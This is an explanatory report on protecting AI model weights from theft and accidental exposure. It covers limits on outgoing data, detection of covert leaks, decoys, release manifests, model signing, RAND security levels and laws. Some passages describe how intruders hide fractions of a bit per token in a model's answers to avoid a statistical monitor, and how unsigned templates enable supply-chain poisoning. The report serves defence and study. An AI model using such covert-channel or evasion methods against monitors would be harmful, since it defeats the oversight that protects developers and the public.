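The delay is useful because it gives the company time to notice the intruder. In a simple formula used by Brown and colleagues, if the chance of detection is *p* each day and the theft takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With *p* at 1%, again only for illustration, a thief who needs 200 days has a 13% chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs 50 days has a 61% chance. Limits on outgoing data therefore depend heavily on good detection, and if nobody is looking for the intruder, they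 only postpone the loss.

A delay may also leave the thief with an outdated model, which is worth less to a rival.

The limit on outgoing data has to apply to the company's total traffic. Rinberg and colleagues describe an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the model from each. For a 1 TB model, each server would send only 100 MB, which might look normal.

Users would soon ignore a checking system that raised false alarms every day. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that can run after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In experiments on four models, the test quickly caught intruders who did not know the seed, but some who knew it went undetected for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

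At 0.03 bits per token, sending a 1 TB model would take about 270 trillion tokens. A 256-bit secret key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. So the test can make bulk theft impractically slow, but it can't protect the passwords and access keys on the same server.

#### Where the limits apply

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was using limits on outgoing data. It called them preliminary and said it expected to lower them over time until weights would be very difficult to remove unnoticed, even for an intruder who had broken into much of its network. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. To introduce the limits, the company had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

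Limits on outgoing data can stop some accidents as well as thefts. An employee who tries to upload a 420 GB folder of checkpoints from a restricted network would hit the limit within minutes. But a developer that publishes its models has to make an exception for approved uploads, and a mistaken upload could get through under the same exception.

Limits on outgoing data also cover only the network where the company applies them. If the weights are in a public S3 bucket, strangers can download them directly from Amazon without using the company's connection. The company can block this route with a bucket policy that accepts requests only from its private network. Someone who carries a drive out of the building also avoids the limits.

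### Logs, decoys and alerts

Any of the controls described so far can fail without anyone noticing. Logs can reveal a failure, but they can miss downloads from open buckets. Google's main audit log does not record who reads public files, so a company with a complete record of its employees' downloads can still have no record of downloads by outsiders. To record those, the owner has to turn on a separate usage log before the exposure.

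An alert based only on download size will often go off during normal work, because weight files are large and a server that restarts has to read all the shards. A company with a thousand servers will see full copies of its models moving around every day. A better alert compares the reader, the destination and the time with what is normal for that job. A server reading its own model is routine, but if a researcher's account reads every shard of another team's model at night, someone should call to check.

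Other alerts, such as those from Access Analyzer, warn of bad settings before anyone has downloaded anything. Staff can dismiss an Access Analyzer warning by marking the access as intended, which is reasonable for a public dataset. But if a colleague later saves private weights in the same bucket, the warning would probably stay dismissed because the bucket's access rules have not changed. Microsoft wrongly dismissed its own scanner's warning about the 38-terabyte link.

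Decoys produce far fewer false alarms because nobody needs them for their work, so almost any access is suspicious. A company can fill a file with random numbers, give it an attractive name, such as that of an unreleased model, and set an alert for anyone who opens it. A fake access key can also trigger an alert when somebody tries to use it. Anthropic lists such decoys, called honeypots, among its security measures.

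A decoy file detects people who search through storage to see what is there, but not someone who already has the real file's address or an employee who uploads the wrong folder. In a public Google bucket, it would produce no alert unless the owner had turned on the separate usage log.

### The cost to researchers

Researchers load, compare and change weights all day, so strict controls slow down their work. If a laboratory's staff make 200 requests a day for access to checkpoints, and each takes three minutes to read properly, approvers would spend ten hours a day reading them. They would soon start approving requests without reading them, and requiring a second signature would then add very little security.

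A company can avoid most requests for copies of model weights by letting researchers experiment on the weights inside a protected network but not copy them out. People then need approval only in the few cases where they must have the files themselves. This costs money, because the company has to build tools for finding faults in a model that researchers can't download.

Anthropic says its stricter checks on code changes did not significantly slow its engineering, partly because it uses Claude to help review routine changes. This is the company's own judgement, and it covers only one of the controls. Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the 5% minimum it had expected to need.

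Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules about staff can slow research, make a company too dependent on a few people, and put off talented applicants. Blocking public access to files causes smaller problems, but Google warns that it can break programs that rely on public files, and advises customers to look for such programs first.

When a control gets in the way of urgent work, people ask for an exception, which may stay in place after the work is finished. Anthropic's plans for 2025 included reducing the number of exceptions to its own controls and bypasses of them.

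## Release manifests, signatures and checks before publication

A release manifest lists the files approved to leave a developer's private storage when it publishes a model. Once someone has decided which files belong on the list, a program can check that each upload contains exactly those files.

### Three lists that are easy to confuse

| List | Contents | Who makes it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
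| Index file | Every tensor and the shard that holds it | The program that saves the model | Helps software load the model |
| Signing manifest | Every file in the model and its hash, with a signature | The publisher or its software | Lets recipients check where the files came from and whether they have changed |
| Release manifest | Every file that may be published and its hash | The people who approve the release | Blocks all other files |

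Only the release manifest determines which files may be published. A secret checkpoint can have a correct index file, and anyone with a signing key can make a valid signing manifest for it, so neither shows that the checkpoint is approved for release.

A release manifest exists before the upload and limits which files go into it. A manifest that a program generates at upload time from whatever is in the folder can look almost the same, since both list files and hashes, but it only records what was uploaded.

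### The release check

A program can carry out the check in five steps:

1. Copy the files intended for publication into a new folder that nobody can change.
2. List every file in that folder, including hidden files and files in subfolders.
3. Compute the hash of each file.
4. Compare the names and hashes with the release manifest.
5. Stop if any file is extra, missing or changed. Otherwise, upload the folder.

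The locked copy prevents anyone from swapping a file between the check and the upload. Hashing a 140 GB model at 500 MB per second takes less than five minutes, which is short compared with the upload.

Hugging Face's upload program also computes hashes, but too late for a check before publication. *Upload files to the Hub* explains that the program hashes files as it uploads them. It also splits a folder with many files into several batches, so the first files can be public before the program has read the last ones. The company releasing the model therefore has to run its own check before uploading.

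The release program can first upload the model to a new private repository, which has no earlier versions to expose. It can then compare the hashes that the hub records for the weight files with those in the manifest, and make the repository public only if they match.

### A checkpoint in the upload folder

Suppose a company is about to publish a model called Nimbus in six shards. An engineer has temporarily saved an internal checkpoint in the release folder as `nimbus-best.safetensors`. Someone has also replaced the third shard with one from an older version, and the licence file is missing. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, part of the check would look like this:

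| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash in the folder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 5e0a | 5e0a | Match |
| `model-00001-of-00006.safetensors` | a917 | a917 | Match |
| `model-00003-of-00006.safetensors` | 40b2 | c8e3 | Changed |
| `nimbus-best.safetensors` | None | 71fd | Extra |
| `LICENSE` | 2d17 | None | Missing |

Any one of the last three results stops the upload.

Suppose the company had instead used a list of forbidden names, with an asterisk standing for any text: `checkpoint*`, `optimizer*`, `*.pt` and `.env`. The internal checkpoint's name matches none of these, so the program would upload it. The company could add `*best*` to the list afterwards, but the next engineer might call a checkpoint `nimbus-good.safetensors`, which the program would also upload.

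A list of permitted file names can be broad enough to include files that shouldn't be published. Hugging Face's upload function has an `ignore_patterns` option for files to leave out and an `allow_patterns` option for files to include. If an employee sets `allow_patterns` to `*.safetensors`, the function will also upload any unreleased checkpoint in the folder that is saved in that format.

| Rule | Internal checkpoint under a new name | Old shard under an approved name |
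|---|---|---|
| Forbidden names | Uploads it | Uploads it |
| Any name ending in `.safetensors` | Uploads it | Uploads it |
| Exact permitted names | Stops it | Uploads it |
| Exact permitted names and hashes | Stops it | Stops it |

The manifest needs hashes to catch errors like the old shard, which has the right name and, because it holds the same tensors, probably the right size too. Only a hash check would detect that the values in those tensors are different.

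These results follow from the rules themselves, but a forbidden list also failed in practice in the Claude Code leak. According to Trend Micro, the package's exclusion list did not cover source maps, so the update included a 59.8 MB one.

The strict rule will sometimes stop a legitimate release. Compressed models are a likely cause, because converting the same weights on two computers can produce files with different hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) traced such differences to how compilers handle certain calculations with decimal numbers. One compiler setting made the files identical on all the platforms they tested, but it is not the default in llama.cpp, a popular program for running and compressing models. A company should therefore list the exact files it tested in the manifest and publish those, rather than convert the model again on release day.

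### Recognising weights under another name

A file called `holiday.jpg` can contain a model. *Magika* (2024) points out that file extensions are easy to lose when someone copies a file's contents, and that people can fake them to get past a security system. A scanner can avoid relying on extensions by reading the contents to identify the file type.

A scanner can recognize GGUF and safetensors files by their contents, even if they have been renamed. GGUF files start with the letters "GGUF". Safetensors files have no such marker, but a scanner can read the header's length from the first eight bytes and check that a valid list of tensors follows. It can also check, as the safetensors library does, that the header is no longer than 100 million bytes and that the first eight bytes, the header and the tensor data add up to the size of the file.

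False alarms should be very rare. Eight random bytes have about a 1 in 180 billion chance of giving a number of 100 million or less. Many real files begin with small numbers, but very few of them continue with a list of tensors.

Galaxy, a platform for analysing scientific data, includes code by Naghsh Nilchi that recognises a safetensors file from its opening bytes. The tool ai_hwaccel identifies safetensors, GGUF and ONNX models by reading at most the first 16 KB of a file. A large model's header can be longer than 16 KB. At roughly 100 bytes per tensor, a model with 707 tensors has a header of about 70 KB, so a scanner has to recognise an incomplete header or keep reading.

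General-purpose tools may also help. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes a free AI system that identifies more than 200 file types from their contents. ADMIN Magazine's *Google Releases Magika 1.0* (2025) lists some of the new types, including PyTorch and ONNX models but not safetensors. A company should test the tool on its own weight files before relying on it.

Encrypting a model hides it from all these scanners. A compressed archive also hides the header unless the scanner unpacks the archive, and if someone splits a weight file, only the first piece has a header.

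A scanner also can't distinguish secret weights from approved ones, because their headers look alike. It is most useful for uploads that should contain no weights, such as a code package or website files, because it can stop at the first weight file it finds. For a model release, it also needs the hashes in the manifest.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, suspicious pickle code and secrets such as access keys, according to Digregorio and colleagues. A private checkpoint in safetensors format would normally pass all of these scans, because none of them checks for accidental publication.

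### How model signing works

Signing mainly protects people who download a model, by letting them check who published the files and whether anyone has changed them since. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers a whole model, including its weights, settings and vocabulary.

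The publisher's software creates the signature as follows:

1. It computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. For very large files, it can hash separate portions at the same time.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a signing manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, often called `model.sig`. The weight files stay exactly as they were.

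A publisher can sign a model with a key it already has, but a thief who steals that key can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids the need for a permanent key. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a short-lived certificate. An automated release program can sign under its own identity.

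Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. Publishers can watch the log for unexpected signings. A company can run a private copy of the service to avoid revealing that it is signing an unreleased model.

The recipient's software then checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected identity, and it hashes the downloaded files again and compares them with the manifest. The recipient has to know which identity to expect, since a stranger can put a valid signature on a malicious model.

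#### Using the same software before publication

The recipient's check is very similar to a release check. IBM tells people who verify its Granite models to make sure no files have been added, removed or changed. Newer versions of the signing software can ignore extra files, according to Sigstore's *Releases*, so users who want a strict check should leave that option off.

A company could use this software for its own releases. The person who approves a model would sign the approved folder, and the release program would check the upload folder against that signature. The signing manifest would also serve as a release manifest. The software ignores Git's own files by default, so the release program would have to exclude them or check them separately.

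#### What the signature covers

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on releases in which the publisher had signed only some files, such as the weights. The attack used unsigned templates and other small files, so the signature did not stop it. Signing and checking the entire release would have. A release manifest should include the chat template and settings as well as the weights.

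Signatures also do not carry over to compressed copies, which many people run. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None of the repositories recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion and check that it gave the same file. In a trial with four repositories, they worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly.

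A person who compresses a model can sign the result, but Liu and Tsai note that the signature proves only who made it. Someone who secretly altered the weights during compression could sign them too.

### Who signs models and who checks them

NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each model just before publication. IBM also signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

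Google tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. In the prototype described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), people uploaded models in the usual way and the site signed each one with the uploader's identity. It then checked the signature and showed users the result. Google (2025) also planned to build the signing software into other model hubs' upload tools.

A signature gives no protection unless someone checks it, and checking has spread more slowly than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that companies running models on their servers still have to set up signature checks themselves. One add-on can check a model before a server starts using it, but only on servers an administrator has marked for checking.

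The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training and again at publication. Otherwise, an insider could change the weights between those two points without anyone noticing. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also suggests that hubs could reject uploads containing files not in the signed manifest. This would catch an extra checkpoint that the company's own check missed, provided the company signed the manifest before the checkpoint entered the folder.

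CoSAI lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, but this protection is narrow. A signature can help a company show that it made a model, and it stops others from passing off their own models as the company's. It does not stop anyone from copying the weights, which work just as well without the signature file.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the parts in a program, which helps a company find out whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, also covers models and datasets.

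In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines on what an AIBOM should contain. They group the entries into seven areas: the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. A model's entry includes its name, version, producer, licence and hash. The hash is the most useful part for protecting weights, because a company with a complete internal inventory could look up an unknown file's hash to find out which model the file belongs to.

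These inventories often have large gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a free tool to create AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool gave them an average completeness score of 54 out of 100. All had the basic fields the format requires, but only 73% listed a licence, 39% listed a dataset and 0.2% had a meaningful description of the model.

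The tool could use only what each model's page already contained, so the low scores mostly reflect the publishers' poor documentation. A company writing an AIBOM from its own records could do much better.

An AIBOM describes what a system contains, and a company may keep one for a model it never intends to publish, so even a complete AIBOM does not replace a release manifest. The free tool also reads repositories already on Hugging Face, which is too late to prevent a mistaken upload.

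### How a release check can fail

The simplest failure is to make the manifest from the wrong folder. Suppose an employee selects `nimbus` instead of `nimbus/release`. A script then lists every file in `nimbus`, signs the list and uses it for the release check. Every file matches, including the unfinished checkpoints and the access keys, because the script made the list from the same folder it is checking.

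To avoid this, the company should make the manifest before the upload, from the files its testers evaluated. Someone other than the uploader should approve it. Approvers also need a readable summary, because a secret checkpoint's hash looks like any other hash. The approved Nimbus model takes up 140 GB and the parent folder 1,400 GB. An approver could easily notice that difference in a summary but would probably miss it in a list of hashes.

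People may also change the manifest to get past the check. If the check blocks a release an hour before a public announcement, the quickest solution is to add the unexpected file to the manifest. The check is stronger if the person uploading the model cannot edit the manifest, though someone with authority to approve changes then has to be available on release day.

Automatic signing does not catch a mistaken upload either. If a hub signed every upload, as Kaggle's prototype did, it would also sign a secret checkpoint that an employee uploaded by accident. The signature would be valid because the employee did upload the file. It could make the leak worse by giving outsiders good evidence that the weights were genuine, and the public log would keep a record of the signing after the company deleted the repository.

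#### Uploads that avoid the check

A release check works only on uploads that go through it. An employee may upload a model through a website, from a personal account or with training software that saves to a hub automatically. Hugging Face also offers a tool that uploads a folder in the background every few minutes, so a check of the first upload would not cover files added later.

Hugging Face's `copy_files` function can also copy files from a private repository to a public one without downloading or re-uploading the weights. An employee who chose the wrong repository would not see the long upload that might otherwise have alerted them, and limits on data leaving the company's network would not apply.

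The company can close many of these routes by letting only its release program write to its public repositories. Employees then could not upload there directly, whether from their own computers or a private repository. They could still create repositories under personal accounts, so the company also needs to restrict who can read the weights.

### Past exposures that a manifest would have stopped

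The judgements below are inferences from how each exposure happened, not results of trials. They assume that the upload had to pass through the check and that the manifest was correct.

| Exposure | Would a release manifest have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's parent folder on Hugging Face, 2025 | Yes, because the folder contained files outside the planned release |
| Claude Code's source map, 2026 | Yes, because the source map was an extra file |
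| Microsoft's WizardLM-2, 2024 | Yes, if only the safety board could approve the manifest |
| OpenAI's early gpt-oss repositories, 2025 | Perhaps, if the manifest also had a release date |
| Anthropic's website drafts, 2026 | Only if the website's storage had refused to show files that were not on the list |
| Microsoft's 38-terabyte link, 2023 | No, because the link gave access to files already in storage |
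| The leaked key to about 1,000 private models, 2025 | No, because the key let its holder download the models directly |
| Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu, 2023 and 2024 | No, because people outside the companies passed on the files |

Whether a manifest would have stopped the release of WizardLM-2 depends on who approved it. The researchers uploaded the files they meant to upload, so their own manifest would have matched, even though the model had not been through the safety test. If the board had listed hashes only for models that had passed, the release program would have found no hash to compare with the upload and would have stopped.

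A manifest might have given false reassurance about the link that exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's data. The researchers intended to publish the file that contained the link, so the file would have been on the approved list. A scanner that looks for secrets inside files, like the one whose warning Microsoft dismissed, was the right tool for catching that mistake.

Anthropic called the Claude Code exposure "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company was introducing measures to prevent a repeat. A manifest would have prevented that release and probably those of Nvidia and Microsoft. None of the three is a confirmed loss of weights that a company meant to keep secret, so the case for using manifests to protect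 secret weights assumes that weights could be exposed by a similar mistake.

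## Security levels, company commitments and laws

To decide how much security a model's weights need, a company has to decide which attackers it wants to keep out. AI companies and researchers often use a scale of five security levels for this, SL1 to SL5, from the American research organisation RAND.

### How RAND built its scale

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. Its researchers then built the scale in four steps:

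1. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, from amateurs to the most capable states.
2. They listed 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine categories. The routes range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Most have been used in real attacks on other kinds of system.
3. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each route was for each group, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The imagined victim was an average technology company with basic security.
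4. They assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks, then adjusted the lists with the experts.

If one kind of eavesdropping scores 1 for criminal gangs but 3 for a state agency, the defence against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 attack routes are likely to be feasible only for the two strongest groups.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a defence |
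|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second login step besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
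| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The feasibility scores summarise expert opinions, not measured success rates. RAND did not intend its lists as a complete standard, so a company that claims to meet SL3 is usually giving its own judgement.

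### Where accidental exposure fits

The scale is based on attacks, but an employee can also expose files by mistakenly making a storage bucket public. RAND treats such mistakes as openings that an attacker could use. Its 38 attack routes include wrong settings, extra copies with weaker protection, and exposed passwords or keys. RAND's examples include Microsoft's 38-terabyte link for wrong settings and leftover training checkpoints for extra copies. RAND also cites figures showing that over 11% of more than 20,000 reported data breaches in the United States involved an organisation accidentally disclosing information.

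Someone who finds an open bucket needs no more skill than an SL1 amateur. A company could therefore spend enough to stop criminal gangs and still lose its weights to a passer-by. RAND warns that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for gaps elsewhere. A rough rule follows from this:

level of a model = lowest level among all the places that hold a full copy

If a forgotten backup of the weights is in a public bucket, the model does not reach SL1, even if its main store meets SL4 and its rented servers meet SL3.

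Several of RAND's measures would help prevent accidental exposure. SL2 includes training staff about configuration errors and keeping track of copies of the weights, and SL3 calls for software that enforces security rules automatically. But RAND's overviews of the five levels do not include a release manifest, so a company that uses the scale to plan its defences against theft also needs a separate check on what its own staff publish.

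### Work on the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to.

The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker with about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work, and up to $1 billion. The draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips.

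The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", small protected areas inside a larger network with no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only approved, signed code. A physical limit on its outgoing connection should stop anyone from sending out the weights even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers between enclaves would require encrypted drives.

This could be a serious problem for developers that train one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make such training impossible. They offer one speculative alternative, in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

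They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Current chips also fall short, because some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, and the makers of commercial AI chips do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the 2024 RAND study, proposed a national effort to reach SL5. Rinberg and colleagues designed their check on a model's answers mainly to help companies move from SL3 to SL4.

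### What developers promise

Anthropic's current policy is less strict than its early ones. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, instead promises to maintain or improve the protections it introduced in May 2025, which are mainly meant to stop non-state attackers.

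The policy includes SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. But it promises to delay its own work where necessary if it has clear evidence that it is significantly ahead of every competitor.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a broad hardening of its systems by July 1, 2027, but it also thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The models that Anthropic believes call for SL4 could therefore arrive before the hardening is complete. The company also says it cannot assure a specific level of protection against future attackers.

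OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A commentary on the April 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that High abilities trigger security controls but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical ones.

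On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, covers security and incident response.

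Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, it notes that the benefit of such security to society depends on other developers taking similar steps.

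The Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights, but the commitments don't specify a security level. For a company that publishes its best models, weight security matters less once the models are public, but it still matters before then. For example, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for testing, and a leak during that time would have defeated the purpose of the delay.

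### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see whether a company has published its policies, but they can rarely tell whether its weights are secure. Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed account of the defences would help attackers.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and discloses each redaction. Its policy requires outside review when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, can request a review of any report, but that review may stay private. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its protections work.

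Company reports can still reveal failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025, but they did not cover these chats until April 2026. The failure did not involve weight security, but it shows that a published safeguard can have a large gap for eleven months.

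The commentary on OpenAI's framework calls for outside audits, or at least the results of tests in which experts try to break in. It also notes that OpenAI had previously declined to disclose security incidents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have made no public commitments on security.

### What the laws require

GovAI points out that company policies like these helped shape the first laws on advanced AI. The laws apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing, measured in arithmetic operations.

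| Law | Who it covers | What they must protect | What they must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The model and its physical infrastructure, with "adequate" cybersecurity | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Unreleased weights, under a published security plan (larger companies only) | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
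| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers, on similar tests to California's | Much the same as in California | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| US export rule, withdrawn in 2025 | Exporters of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Weights, which needed a licence before going to many destinations | Not mainly a reporting rule |

#### The European Union

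The AI Act comes closest to covering accidents explicitly. Recital 115, part of its explanatory introduction, lists "accidental model leakage" among the dangers that cybersecurity measures should take into account. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create legal duties.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. They must also keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, which should help them find forgotten copies. These protections apply until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already available for download.

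The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or serious damage to property. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and lists the exfiltration of weights as an example. A storage bucket that was open for an hour with no downloads would probably not count as such a breach. If the logs showed that an outsider had downloaded every shard, the company would struggle to argue that it had nothing to report.

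The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### California and New York

California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires larger developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by both insiders and outsiders. A mistaken upload could show that a company had not followed its framework, and the penalty for failing to do so is up to $1 million per violation.

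The reporting duty is much narrower. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that definition, a company would not have to report that its most capable model's weights were taken from a publicly accessible storage bucket if nobody was hurt.

New York's legislature first passed a broader version in June 2025, which listed the "inadvertent release" of weights as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. That would have covered an employee uploading a dangerous model by mistake. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it much closer to California's law, so the final version probably excludes most accidents that cause no injuries.

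In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a wider definition of a critical safety incident than California's. It would include unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would more clearly cover a stranger's download from an open storage bucket, but it might still miss an exposure in which the company can't tell whether anyone copied the files.

#### The withdrawn export rule

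In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It restricted exports of advanced chips and was the first US rule to control exports of model weights. It exempted published weights and the weights of closed models no more powerful than the best open-weight model. It also made exceptions for companies from the United States and certain allied countries.

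Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. If the rule had taken effect, a company that left controlled weights open to foreign downloads might have made an unlicensed export and faced civil penalties, which US export law can impose without proof of intent. The company could have argued that files on a public site count as published, but the withdrawal left that argument untested.

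### The record of confirmed theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, however, RAND wrote that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and Miqu. The two statements are compatible if "theft" means a break-in by an intruder, because both models leaked through people who had received them with permission.

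The main incidents of 2026 do not clearly change that finding. Nobody has confirmed that outsiders copied private weights in the Hugging Face break-in or through the reported access to Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody has confirmed that the Numbat weights came from Anthropic, either.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies may also keep a theft quiet, and the reporting laws give them considerable discretion to do so.

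### Cost, speed and smaller companies

Strict security is expensive, in large part because it takes up working time. RAND found that its experts disagreed most about measures likely to slow staff down or limit collaboration. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes an attempt to measure how much extreme security reduces productivity, by building small versions of the company's main systems under those conditions. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years, and postponed the project's first phase so staff could work on more general improvements. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes left out most of the physical security, and Anthropic's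 public update included no figure for the lost productivity.

Protecting research ideas as well as weights would add to the burden. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's approach to cover such ideas and warned that some measures could need government support and years of preparation. They advise companies to weigh each idea's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. To limit the cost, the SL5 Task Force would prepare only the measures that take longest to put in place, and decide later whether to use them.

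These costs apply mostly to SL4 and SL5, so they don't justify leaving a checkpoint in public storage. Blocking public access to a bucket costs very little, and RAND notes that companies get many basic protections just by using modern cloud services.

Rules that require defences against the strongest attackers could also favour the largest companies. A firm with thirty employees could not staff eight layers of security, and a law that required SL5 might leave only a few companies able to build leading models. California exempts companies below a revenue threshold from having to publish a security plan. But the harm from leaked weights depends on what the model can do, and a young company with little revenue could train a model as dangerous as a large company's.
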